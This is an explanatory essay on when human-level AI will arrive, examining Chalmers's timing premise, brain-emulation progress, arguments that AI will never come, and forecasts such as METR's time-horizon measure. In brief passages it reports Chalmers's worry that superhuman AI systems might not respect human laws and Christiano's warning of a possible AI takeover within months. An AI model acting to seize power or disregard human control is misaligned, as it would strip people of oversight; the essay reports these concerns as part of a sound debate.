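# When human-level AI will arrive: whether "before long" means within centuries or by 2035

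## The timing premise and what "before long" means

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI at least as capable as a person across the range of intellectual work. Most current forecasts call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term with no agreed definition. Some people expect it within a few years, others think it could take much longer, and a few prominent industry figures think it is already here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that Huang declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said much the same. Neither defined the term. Much of the current debate is about whether human-level AI will arrive by about 2035.

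Philosophers have debated a much looser version of the question, which grew out of an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". His reasoning does not imply any date for that first machine.

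### The argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's idea as a numbered argument, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step they rejected. ("Singularity" is a popular name for the intelligence explosion.) David Chalmers is a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, and he gave three labels a special meaning. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

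1. There will be AI, before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise, one from the possibility of emulating a brain and the other from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence. For the step to AI+, he argues that people can extend whatever method produced AI. Awret pointed out in his *Introduction* (2012) to a journal symposium on the paper that the step to AI++ assumes a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Only the first premise, the timing premise, is about when human-level AI will arrive, and someone can accept it while doubting either of the later steps.

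Two of Chalmers's simplifications affect what would count as the arrival of human-level AI. He assumes that a single measure can rank the intelligence of any two systems, which he admits people might question. He also measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, including what a system is disposed to do. A machine that matched an average person's performance would therefore satisfy the premise whether or not it was conscious.

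### Defeaters

In this argument, a defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers reasons that someone who can do something will do it if they want to enough and the circumstances are reasonably favourable. A defeater can therefore be situational, such as a disaster, or motivational, as when people don't care to build AI or decide to stop others from building it.

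The definition of a defeater has to be narrow. If it covered anything that prevented superintelligence, the conclusion would be close to trivial, because it would say only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. Difficulty therefore doesn't count as a defeater. If finding the right algorithms takes a thousand years of uninterrupted research, the timing premise is false. A war that destroyed the laboratories would be a defeater, so it would not make the premise false. Shortages are harder to classify. Chalmers allowed that a lack of resources might count either as an unfavourable circumstance or as a sign that people never had the capacity, and thought the difference would matter little for his purposes. It matters more for a forecast about 2035, because a five-year shortage makes little difference over centuries but could easily make that forecast wrong.

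### The three time phrases

Chalmers stipulated these lengths of time and did not think their exact values very important. "Before long" means within centuries. "Soon after" means within decades, though he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable given how computer technology keeps advancing. "Before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters", and he took the two "soon afters" to add a century or so.

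Splitting that extra century evenly gives each of the two later steps up to fifty years. If AI arrives in 2035, AI+ would then follow by 2085 and AI++ by 2135. If AI arrives in 2235, the dates become 2285 and 2335. On the quicker reading, with five years for each step, AI++ would come by 2045 or 2245. Both starting dates satisfy the timing premise, and the two hundred years between them carry over in full to the conclusion because each later step is timed from the arrival of the system before it.

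"Within centuries" is a little vague, but about three centuries fits the way Chalmers used the phrase. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 response to 26 commentaries on his paper, he allowed the rest of this century and two more for emulating a brain together with its body and surroundings. By these "seat-of-the-pants estimates", as he called them, the latest date the premise allows is around 2300.

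Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries, though most of the people who took the idea seriously talked about decades. The predictions he cites from Good, Vernor Vinge, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ray Kurzweil all fall between 2000 and 2030, and he distrusted the methods behind some of them. One method extrapolated the growth of computing power, but Chalmers thought the main bottleneck was software, because researchers had to find the right algorithms and nobody had come close. Another estimated when people would be able to emulate a whole human brain, and his impression was that most neuroscientists found those estimates overoptimistic. Moving from decades to centuries made the prediction "conservative rather than radical" and still kept it near enough to be interesting. It also means the claim takes a very long time to test, since almost nothing before 2035 could settle it except the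 arrival of AI.

### Hanson's objection

By Awret's account, the economist Robin Hanson agreed with all three premises but thought the conclusion too weak to be significant. Hanson argued in his commentary that IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect) and culture keeps accumulating. These trends would eventually bring civilisation to superintelligence, he argued, so the conclusion needs no special argument about machines designing machines.

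Chalmers replied that Hanson was ignoring "the crucial temporal element". A gain of three IQ points a decade for 300 years adds up to 90 points, which might be enough to reach AI+ but is far smaller than the gap between a mouse and a human. Cultural and economic development is perhaps more powerful, but on Hanson's own estimate it took about 100,000 years to produce a gain that large. The time limit therefore matters, because ordinary growth might well produce superintelligence eventually but would have to speed up enormously to do so within centuries.

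Chalmers added that Hanson gave no argument for expecting such a speed-up, which seems a bit harsh. Awret describes Hanson as extrapolating from long-run historical and economic trends that are clearly exponential, and exponential growth produces more change in each century than in the one before. One can doubt that the trends will continue and still accept that Hanson gave an argument.

Hanson responded to the time limit itself in a blog post, *When Is “Soon”?*, arguing that calling a development "soon" means little until one compares it with the speed of another process that matters. If a doctor told him he would die of cancer soon, he would want to know whether he would die before a cure was found, or before he had finished raising his children. He might not mind a cancer that moved ten times faster than expected if those other processes moved a hundred times faster.

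Chalmers worried that AI+ systems would have vastly more power than humans and little reason to respect human laws. Hanson thought this worry made sense if a single machine shot ahead of everyone else. But if the whole of civilisation speeds up instead, so that the next 300 years hold as much change as the last 100,000, each generation would have roughly as much power as the generations it overlaps with, and could manage its conflicts with them much as our ancestors did.

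Both points seem right, and they are compatible. A limit in calendar years lets people check a prediction but does not tell them what it means for their plans, for which the difference between 2035 and 2235 is very large. For a student who begins seven years of medical training in 2026, human-level AI in 2035 would arrive two years after graduation, while human-level AI in 2235 would have no bearing on the choice of career. Hanson's objection does little to weaken the timing premise, which is only about when human-level AI will arrive. It is a much stronger objection to inferring how disruptive the change will be directly from "within centuries".

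### Chalmers's own dates

Chalmers's personal expectations were more specific than his premise. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within the next three decades, or by 2040, and he put the probability of its arrival before 2100 at somewhere over one-half. He gave no probability for arrival by 2040, but a forecast of 2035 was optimistic by his standard at the time.

He has since moved towards earlier dates. Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, which began as a talk in November 2022, left open whether human-level AI would arrive within a decade. (Large language models are the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.) In an afterword dated July 2023, he wrote that OpenAI's model GPT-3 had often seemed on a par with a sophisticated child, and that its successor GPT-4 often, though not always, seemed on a par with a knowledgeable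 young adult. He added that it was reasonable to shorten expected timelines insofar as progress had been faster than expected. Before a lecture at Washington University in St. Louis in September 2024, he told WashU's *Q&A* that language models were the first systems for which a comparison with human-level intelligence "starts to be a serious question".

In his most recent remarks, a June 2026 interview on Chris Hayes's podcast Why Is This Happening? (*Are you a 'PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE'?*, 2026), Chalmers said that as a student he would have guessed that human-level AI might not happen for a hundred years. He said progress over the previous 15 years had been much faster than he and many others expected, and people were now seriously asking whether it could happen in the next five. He judged existing systems at least as good as an average human at "all kinds of things", including mathematics,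 coding, writing and even philosophy, though perhaps not yet as good as the very best people. Asked whether AI would eventually match or exceed the best humans at many of these things, he answered "definitely yes".

He attributed the five-year question to other people and gave no new date or probability to replace those of 2010. His remarks still point toward an earlier arrival, and one of his old reasons for caution now looks weaker by his own account. In 2010 he thought the shortage was of algorithms and that hardware trends were a poor guide. In the 2026 interview he said that the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, which set off the current wave of AI, used an architecture much like those researchers had used for some time, and that the big difference was computing power.

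### What people disagree about when they disagree about 2035

The words "optimistic" and "pessimistic" are confusing in this debate because each has two senses. A forecast can be optimistic in expecting AI earlier than the evidence warrants, or in expecting the result to be good. These don't always go together. In a 2026 interview, for example, Chalmers expected rapid progress to continue but found it very difficult to be optimistic about the consequences, which he thought could include human extinction, or a widespread loss of purpose once machines do all the work. In what follows, both words refer only to dates, so an optimistic date is too early and a pessimistic one is too late.

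Forecasters also rarely mean a single year. They spread their probability over many years and often summarise it by a median date, the year by which they give the event a 50% chance of having happened. For example, Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. His median date is therefore 2034, but he thinks AGI is just as likely to arrive later or never, and he leaves a 25% chance that it won't have arrived by 2045.

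A median date doesn't show how widely a forecast is spread. Two forecasters might share a median of 2034 while one gives a 5% chance to dates after 2045 and the other gives 40%. A forecaster who thinks there is a 60% chance that human-level AI will never exist has no median date. Chalmers's 2010 statements put his median before 2100 and, if by "surprised" he meant a probability below one-half, after 2040.

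If human-level AI arrives "before long" in the sense of by 2035, it also arrives within centuries, but the reverse does not follow. So nobody can consistently think arrival by 2035 more likely than arrival by 2300, though many people can think it far less likely. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford, told Wiblin (2026) in July 2026 that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. That is a reason to doubt arrival by 2035, but not to doubt the timing premise. Chalmers made the same point to one of his commentators, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, who had argued from the state of AI at the time that human-level AI was far off. Chalmers answered that the distance might cast doubt on claims about years and perhaps decades, but did little to undermine a claim about centuries.

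If human-level AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2035, that should reduce confidence in "within centuries" mainly for people who had put most of their confidence in the early date. Leaving defeaters aside, suppose someone gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, an 85% chance of arriving later but before 2300, and a 5% chance of taking longer or never arriving. Their confidence in "within centuries" is 95%. If 2036 begins without human-level AI and they learn nothing else, that confidence should fall to about 94% (85% divided by the remaining 90%). An optimist who gives the same three outcomes 80%, 15% and 5% also starts at 95%, but should fall to 75% (15% divided by the remaining 20%).

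Because of the clause about defeaters, the premise also differs from a prediction of what will actually happen. It covers only what people would achieve if nothing stopped them from using their abilities, whereas most forecasts for 2035 take account of wars, shortages and bans. Someone who expects governments to permanently ban the research can accept the timing premise and still predict that human-level AI will never exist.

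Rejecting the premise requires a much stronger view than doubting that human-level AI will arrive by 2035. One would have to believe that people who wanted to build it would fail even with several centuries of reasonably favourable conditions, either because the problem is too hard to solve in that time or because no machine could ever do what a human mind does.

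## Arguments that human-level AI will come within centuries, and that it will never come

The timing premise needs support of its own, because the later steps of the intelligence-explosion argument all assume that human-level AI already exists. Chalmers relied mainly on the possibility of copying a brain. In his 2010 paper Chalmers set this argument out in three steps:

1. The human brain is a machine.
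2. People will be able to emulate it before long.
3. An emulation of it would be AI.

If all three are true, there will be AI before long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers defined a machine as a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Every other organ appears to be one, and he saw no good evidence that the brain is an exception. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce roughly how it behaves. Chalmers expected this to become possible because he thought a computer could simulate physical processes to any desired accuracy, and because scientists keep getting better at simulating biological machinery. The third step is nearly true by definition, because he measured intelligence by behaviour.

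Only the second step involves a date, and it doesn't require anyone to understand how intelligence works. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) explain why in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap published by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. An emulator needs a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. It doesn't need a theory of why a piece of cortex has the structure it has, much as a scribe can copy a book in a language he can't read. So the common objection that nobody knows what intelligence is doesn't defeat the argument. The argument does depend on how much detail the copy needs, which is also unknown.

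### Decades or three centuries

Chalmers gave a rough timeline in his 2012 reply to his commentators. He thought it more than likely that by the end of this century people would be able to make very good simulations of individual cells, their connections, and how those connections change with experience. He allowed a second century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and a third for the body and its interactions with the environment.

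Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap was more optimistic, and Chalmers was a little sceptical of it. They asked when $1 million would buy enough processing power to run a human brain in real time, if computing kept getting cheaper at its historical rate. They used two rates, a faster one based on supercomputers and a slower one based on ordinary commodity machines, and the answer varied enormously with the level of detail:

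- A network of simple neurons that either fire or don't would be affordable in 2019 at the faster rate and 2042 at the slower one.
- An electrophysiological model, which splits each neuron into about ten thousand compartments and tracks their electrical state, would be affordable in 2033 or 2068.
- A model that also tracks the proteins in each compartment would have to wait until 2048 or 2093.
- A model of the random behaviour of single molecules would have to wait until 2111 or 2201.

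A project with $1 billion could bring the earlier dates forward by 11 years and the later ones by 19. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if electrophysiological models are enough, human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of this century.

Even the last of these dates falls within Chalmers's three centuries. I wouldn't put much weight on that, since the date is based on the assumption that computing will keep getting exponentially cheaper for almost two hundred years.

 

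The dates also cover only computing power, which has proved a poor guide to when emulation will arrive. By the same method, Sandberg and Bostrom judged in 2008 that emulating a honeybee, which has 950,000 neurons, was already feasible at a fairly high level of detail, but eighteen years later nobody has faithfully emulated a roundworm, which has about 300.

### Where brain emulation stands

Brain emulation lacks the data it needs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what had changed since the Oxford roadmap. An emulation needs a wiring map, or connectome, which researchers make by slicing and imaging a dead brain. It also needs recordings of living neurons, because the wiring alone doesn't determine how strongly or how quickly each neuron responds.

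Wiring maps have improved a great deal. The record in 2020 was half a fly's brain, with 25,000 neurons and 21 million connections. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the largest complete map by number of neurons, which covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. It has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and took a decade of collaboration. A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons.

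| Animal | Neurons | Largest detailed wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Complete, for about ten individuals | About half | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Fruit fly | Over 166,000, including nerve cord | Complete | Tens of thousands | Januszewski and Jain; Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses | About 1 million | Zanichelli and colleagues |
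| Human | About 86 billion | About 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain | Very small local samples | Zanichelli and colleagues |

In the human sample, researchers had fully checked only 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons. Checking is expensive because people have to correct the mistakes that software makes when it traces neurons through the images. But the cost per finished neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. A short companion to the review, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), projects a cost of around $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to $86 billion.

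The mouse brain is the next big target for mapping. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that correcting a map of the whole brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion and take up to 17 years. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who worked on the review, sees a path to a map in about five years for $100 million. Researchers can swell brain tissue until ordinary light microscopes can image its connections, label each neuron with its own combination of proteins, and leave more of the tracing to AI.

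Recording living neurons is harder. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. By Schons's figures, the best optical methods sample a million cells about 20 times a second, while a whole human brain would need 17.2 trillion measurements a second, almost a million times more. Recording rates have risen about a thousandfold in 40 years. If that pace continued, closing the gap would take roughly another 80 years, until shortly after the end of Chalmers's first century. The pace may slow, because Zanichelli and colleagues think physical limits could cap the number of neurons anyone can record. They hope to avoid having to record a whole human brain by learning, in small animals, how to infer what a neuron does from its structure and chemistry.

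Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain already exist, but their size overstates how closely they match one. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of natural speed, for about five minutes of brain time. According to Schons, they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron five to ten times too few connections. The faster of Sandberg and Bostrom's two computing trends had put a real-time network of simple neurons within reach of a $1 million budget by 2019, and the hardware used at Fudan suggests that this was too optimistic.

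The most publicised recent result is a virtual fly, described in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The company linked a model of about 140,000 simplified neurons and 50 million connections to a simulated body with 87 joints. The fly walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and ate. But the brain model did less of this than the video suggested, because a handful of its output neurons steered controllers that engineers had trained separately to imitate a fly's movements. Visual input had little effect on the fly's behaviour, and the model largely lacked learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

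The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and colleagues connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body and trained the combination to walk. If a worm's wiring can make a fly's body walk, good walking is weak evidence that a model has captured a fly's brain. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the company's model was not "a full blown copy of a fly".

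The extra century Chalmers allows for simulating a body and its surroundings is probably generous. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this would need only a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to simulate the brain. But Eon's engineers found that connecting the brain to the body was a hard scientific problem, because nobody knows exactly how a given pattern of neural firing should move a leg.

Most researchers expect human brain emulation to take decades. Schons thinks it likely "in the next few decades", and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts it a few decades away. These estimates aren't independent, because one of the institute's scientists helped write the 2025 review. Some nearer-term plans are more ambitious. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon wants to emulate a mouse brain within two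 years, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project that will spend five years just collecting data for a model of the human brain. None of this makes a human emulation by 2035 look likely. But a critic of the second step needs an obstacle that would obviously take centuries to overcome, and researchers haven't found one.

### The evolutionary argument

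Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without any intelligence or foresight to guide it, so people, who have both, should be able to produce it much faster. He also suggested a more careful version, in which evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", to exclude divine help and extraordinary luck.

The fact that evolution produced human-level intelligence is a good reason to think that some natural process can produce it. It is a weaker reason to expect a machine version within centuries. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years, so doing the same work in 300 years would require going about a million times faster. Foresight and fast computers might well provide that speedup, but the argument doesn't show that they would.

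Chalmers also faced an objection that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined in their commentary. Intelligent observers can exist only where intelligence has evolved, so the fact that it evolved on Earth may be very weak evidence of how hard that was.

Suppose, for example, that so many planets are suitable for life that intelligence would evolve somewhere whether the rate is one in a thousand planets or one in a billion. At either rate, all observers would find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, so they can't use that fact to tell which rate is correct. If the rate is one in a billion, our ancestors were extremely lucky, and engineers who set up a similar process on a computer should expect it to fail.

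Shulman and Bostrom also looked for ways to rescue the argument. One is the self-indication assumption, a principle for reasoning about one's own existence, which says that people should favour hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number. In the example, there are a million times as many intelligent species under the first hypothesis as under the second. If each species has about the same number of members, someone who initially thought the two equally likely should favour the first by a million to one. Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to the assumption, but it is controversial, partly because it seems to let people draw sweeping conclusions about the universe without observing it.

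The other way is to look for intelligence that evolved separately from ours. Octopuses are the usual example. Human observers had to have intelligent ancestors, but they didn't have to share a planet with intelligent octopuses, so the selection effect doesn't cancel the evidence octopuses provide. That evidence is limited, because octopuses fall well short of human intelligence and the last steps to human intelligence may have been the hard ones. According to Awret, Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the evolution of human-level intelligence on an Earth-like planet is not exceedingly improbable.

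Chalmers accepted that these problems, along with the complexity of evolution's history, raised real doubts. In 2012 he therefore relied mainly on the emulation argument and gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. That was sensible, because an emulator starts from a working brain, and how hard that brain was to evolve doesn't matter.

### Too far off, or too complex

Some of Chalmers's critics argued that human-level AI was further off than he thought, not that it was impossible. Igor Aleksander pointed to the state of existing AI, which is an objection to its arriving within decades but not within centuries. He also argued that designing a system more intelligent than people would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of the human mind. Chalmers answered that brute-force emulation could come first, and researchers could then gain understanding by experimenting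 on the emulation. Machine learning and artificial evolution might not follow the human design at all.

Arkady Plotnitsky, a philosopher and cultural theorist, thought that brains might be too complex to emulate before long, and that evolution might have depended on more complexity than anyone could reproduce. He also denied that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as one likes. Chalmers replied that he had defined "before long" as within centuries with this kind of problem in mind. If someone expects emulation in 30 years and it takes nine times as long, the timing premise is still true. He also replied that any process similar to evolution would do if it produced an intelligent system, so nobody would have to replay evolution's whole history.

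The extra time helps only if the difficulty is moderate. The final row of Sandberg and Bostrom's table, for a simulation at the quantum level, has question marks instead of dates. If intelligent behaviour depended on quantum details throughout the brain, three centuries might be no better than three decades. Plotnitsky would therefore have to show that those details affect what people do. Showing that the brain has them isn't enough, since everything physical does, including the heart.

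### What an argument for "never" has to show

Arguments that human-level AI will never come must meet a high standard, because Chalmers's claim is modest. It is only about behaviour, and it allows the AI to be an ordinary computer or to exploit some other physical process. Several famous objections to AI are compatible with it.

John Searle and Ned Block argued that a machine could behave exactly like a person and still have no mind. Searle imagined someone who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Block imagined a machine that looks up every reply in a gigantic table. David Chalmers disagreed with both about minds, but his argument about human-level AI didn't depend on who was right. Searle and Block both accepted that a machine could behave correctly, and such a machine would change the world whether or not it understood anything.

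Hubert Dreyfus argued that human thought doesn't consist of following explicit rules, so a rule-following program could never reproduce it. He allowed that the brain might still be a mechanical system of another kind, such as a network of simple connected units, in which case people could try to build an artificial one. To rule out human-level behaviour in machines, his argument would have to apply to every mechanism, including the brain.

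Other critics thought AI would lack something essential. Among the commentators, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield stressed understanding, Francis Heylighen stressed the body and its surroundings, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn stressed culture. Chalmers answered that engineers could include these things, for example by giving an AI a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems. Greenfield also held that the brain is non-computational, but that alone wouldn't prevent someone from building a non-computational machine. These critics would have to show that the missing ingredient affects behaviour and that no artificial system could ever have it.

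Chalmers thought the most important remaining objection was that the brain isn't wholly mechanical. A strong form of dualism holds that the mind is non-physical and affects what the body does. If that is true and nobody could reproduce the mind's contribution, human-level AI might be impossible. Chalmers is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism about consciousness, but he saw little evidence for this one, though he didn't consider the question entirely settled.

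### Gödel's theorem and classes of computation

The philosopher J. R. Lucas tried to prove in 1961 that people can do something no machine can. He used a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how to construct, for any consistent set of formal rules that a computer could apply and that is rich enough for arithmetic, a true statement that the rules can't prove. Lucas reasoned that whatever machine someone proposed as a model of his mind, he could see that its Gödel statement was true, while the machine couldn't prove it. He concluded that no such machine could be a complete model of his mind. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument further and proposed that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

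The usual reply is that the Gödel statement is guaranteed to be true only if the rules are consistent. A mathematician may be able to see that a simple system's rules are consistent, but nobody can see this for a system as complicated as a human mind. Lucas can establish only that the statement is true if the rules are consistent, and the machine can prove that too. Chalmers, who had criticised Penrose's version in 1995, also pointed out that Penrose regards the brain as a mechanical system, including its quantum processes. If nature can use such processes to produce intelligence, engineers may be able to use them too.

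Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher who works on logic and AI, made a related argument about classes of computation. He held that AI can never compute more than a Turing machine, an idealised ordinary computer, but that humans belong to a higher class of systems that can, so AI can never reach human level. Chalmers saw little reason to accept that humans are in the higher class. If they are, some physical process in the brain must put them there, and he saw no obvious reason why an artificial system couldn't use the same process.

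Both arguments have a further problem if the question is about behaviour. Because a person's life is finite, it includes only a finite number of distinguishable situations and responses, and a computer could in principle reproduce any finite set of responses from a table like the one Block imagined. So Lucas, Penrose or Bringsjord would need to identify something that people reliably do and that no computer could match even over a human lifetime. Seeing the truth of ever more complicated Gödel statements wouldn't qualify, because people get tired and make mistakes long before they run out of statements. Most people also never prove one, so a machine could equal an average person without proving any.

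### Complex systems and the cost of learning

The table is far too large to build. Two more recent arguments are harder to dismiss because they concern what people can build.

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith use the mathematics of complex systems to argue that no model can capture human intelligence well enough to reproduce it. In their view, a computer can run only what someone can express as a mathematical model, whether people write the equations or a learning program fits them to data. Such models work well for systems like the solar system, whose parts and forces stay the same. The brain, however, constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, its elements and their interactions change, and its behaviour depends on its history and context. Data from its past are therefore not a representative sample of its future. Landgrebe and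 Smith also expect that machines will never master human language.

An emulation doesn't have to predict exactly what a particular person will say next week, which nobody can do. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a chaotic system will drift away from even an excellent copy of itself, so they require only that the emulation stay within the range of behaviour one would expect from the original, given the same noise. Similarly, a weather simulation can produce a realistic storm without predicting the date of a real one. An AI that isn't an emulation has even more freedom, since it can do a person's work without resembling any person. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that competent behaviour is out of reach, and language has become a difficult example for them since GPT-4.

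Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human-level AI is possible in principle but argue that nobody could find it by machine learning in any realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer who has perfect data about how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method that could ever exist. The engineer has to find a program of limited length that behaves as people do slightly more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this task is intractable, given standard assumptions in complexity theory. As the situations become more complicated, the computation required soon exceeds any resources that people could have. They regard today's AI systems as decoys at best.

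The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied in 2024 that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no efficient method can succeed for every possible pattern of situations and behaviour, but human behaviour is one highly structured pattern and may be much easier to learn than the worst case. Problems that are intractable in the worst case are often manageable in practice. For example, engineers train enormous neural networks every day, although training even a very small one is intractable in the worst case. To repair the argument, van Rooij and colleagues would have to describe what is special about human behaviour and prove that learning this pattern is also intractable.

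Even a repaired proof would leave two gaps. It would apply only to imitating people, but a machine could be as capable as a person while behaving quite differently. It would also apply only to learning from examples of behaviour, not to copying the structure of a brain, so anyone using this theorem to argue that human-level AI will never come would have to rebut the emulation argument separately.

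### The path that progress has taken

Chalmers doesn't specify in either of his arguments how AI will first arrive. In 2010 he listed four possible methods: emulating a brain, evolving AI artificially, programming it directly, and machine learning, in which a system improves through exposure to data or an environment. He doubted that direct programming would succeed but didn't rule out any of the others. He also admitted that every method had proved surprisingly difficult, and that researchers had long been too optimistic about their own methods.

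Since then, machine learning has produced the progress that changed people's expectations. Large language models draw very little on brain mapping. Schons compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without copying a bird's feathers or muscles, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025* describes modern AI as fundamentally different from brains in its design. Machine learning has helped brain mapping more than the reverse, by doing much of the work of tracing neurons.

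The emulation argument is still the better reason to expect human-level AI within centuries, because researchers could fall back on emulation if machine learning stalls. Even someone who thinks language models are a dead end can accept it. But it is almost no help in judging whether human-level AI will arrive by 2035, because nobody is close to emulating a mouse, let alone a person. Such an early date depends on how far machine learning can go in the next nine years.

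## The case that 2035 is too late

The case for an early date starts from the length of the software tasks that the best AI systems can complete, which has doubled every few months since 2019. A few more years of doubling would take it past a full year of human work. Many who think 2035 is too late also argue that AI has begun to speed up AI research, so progress could soon outpace this trend.

### Who expects it sooner

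Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that "powerful AI" could be as little as one to two years away, though it could also take considerably longer. By powerful AI he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which is well above the level of an ordinary person. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it could achieve that in this one occupation without having built human-level AI. Both companies raise money on the promise of rapid progress, which is a reason to also consider forecasters who don't sell AI.

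The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a research group whose best-known members are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that 2027 would probably bring a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI so capable that an AI company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The group also put the chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Such a system would easily count as human-level AI, so the group gives human-level AI at least that chance of arriving within fourteen months of the forecast.

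Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, said in March 2026 that the strong quantitative signs against imminent transformative AI were gone. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Losing evidence against an early date is weaker than having evidence for one, but by November Christiano had gone further. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI was on pace for very rapid progress very soon, with a potential takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

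Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, is a little more cautious. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. But unless someone slows development down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to reach the end of 2028 without anything close to one.

Opinion moved quickly during 2026. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* gives the example of the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and two months later called them "alien tools" that were rocking his profession.

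### How METR measures a time horizon

The trend that forecasters cite most often comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It was unclear what scores on ordinary AI benchmarks meant in the real world, so Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced a measure that expresses ability as a length of time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

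METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses an expert's estimate. It then runs each AI model on every task six times and scores the results automatically.

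Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline. One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one-half, so h is the 50% horizon. For an 80% chance of success, (t/h)^b has to equal one quarter. If b were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of only four hours.

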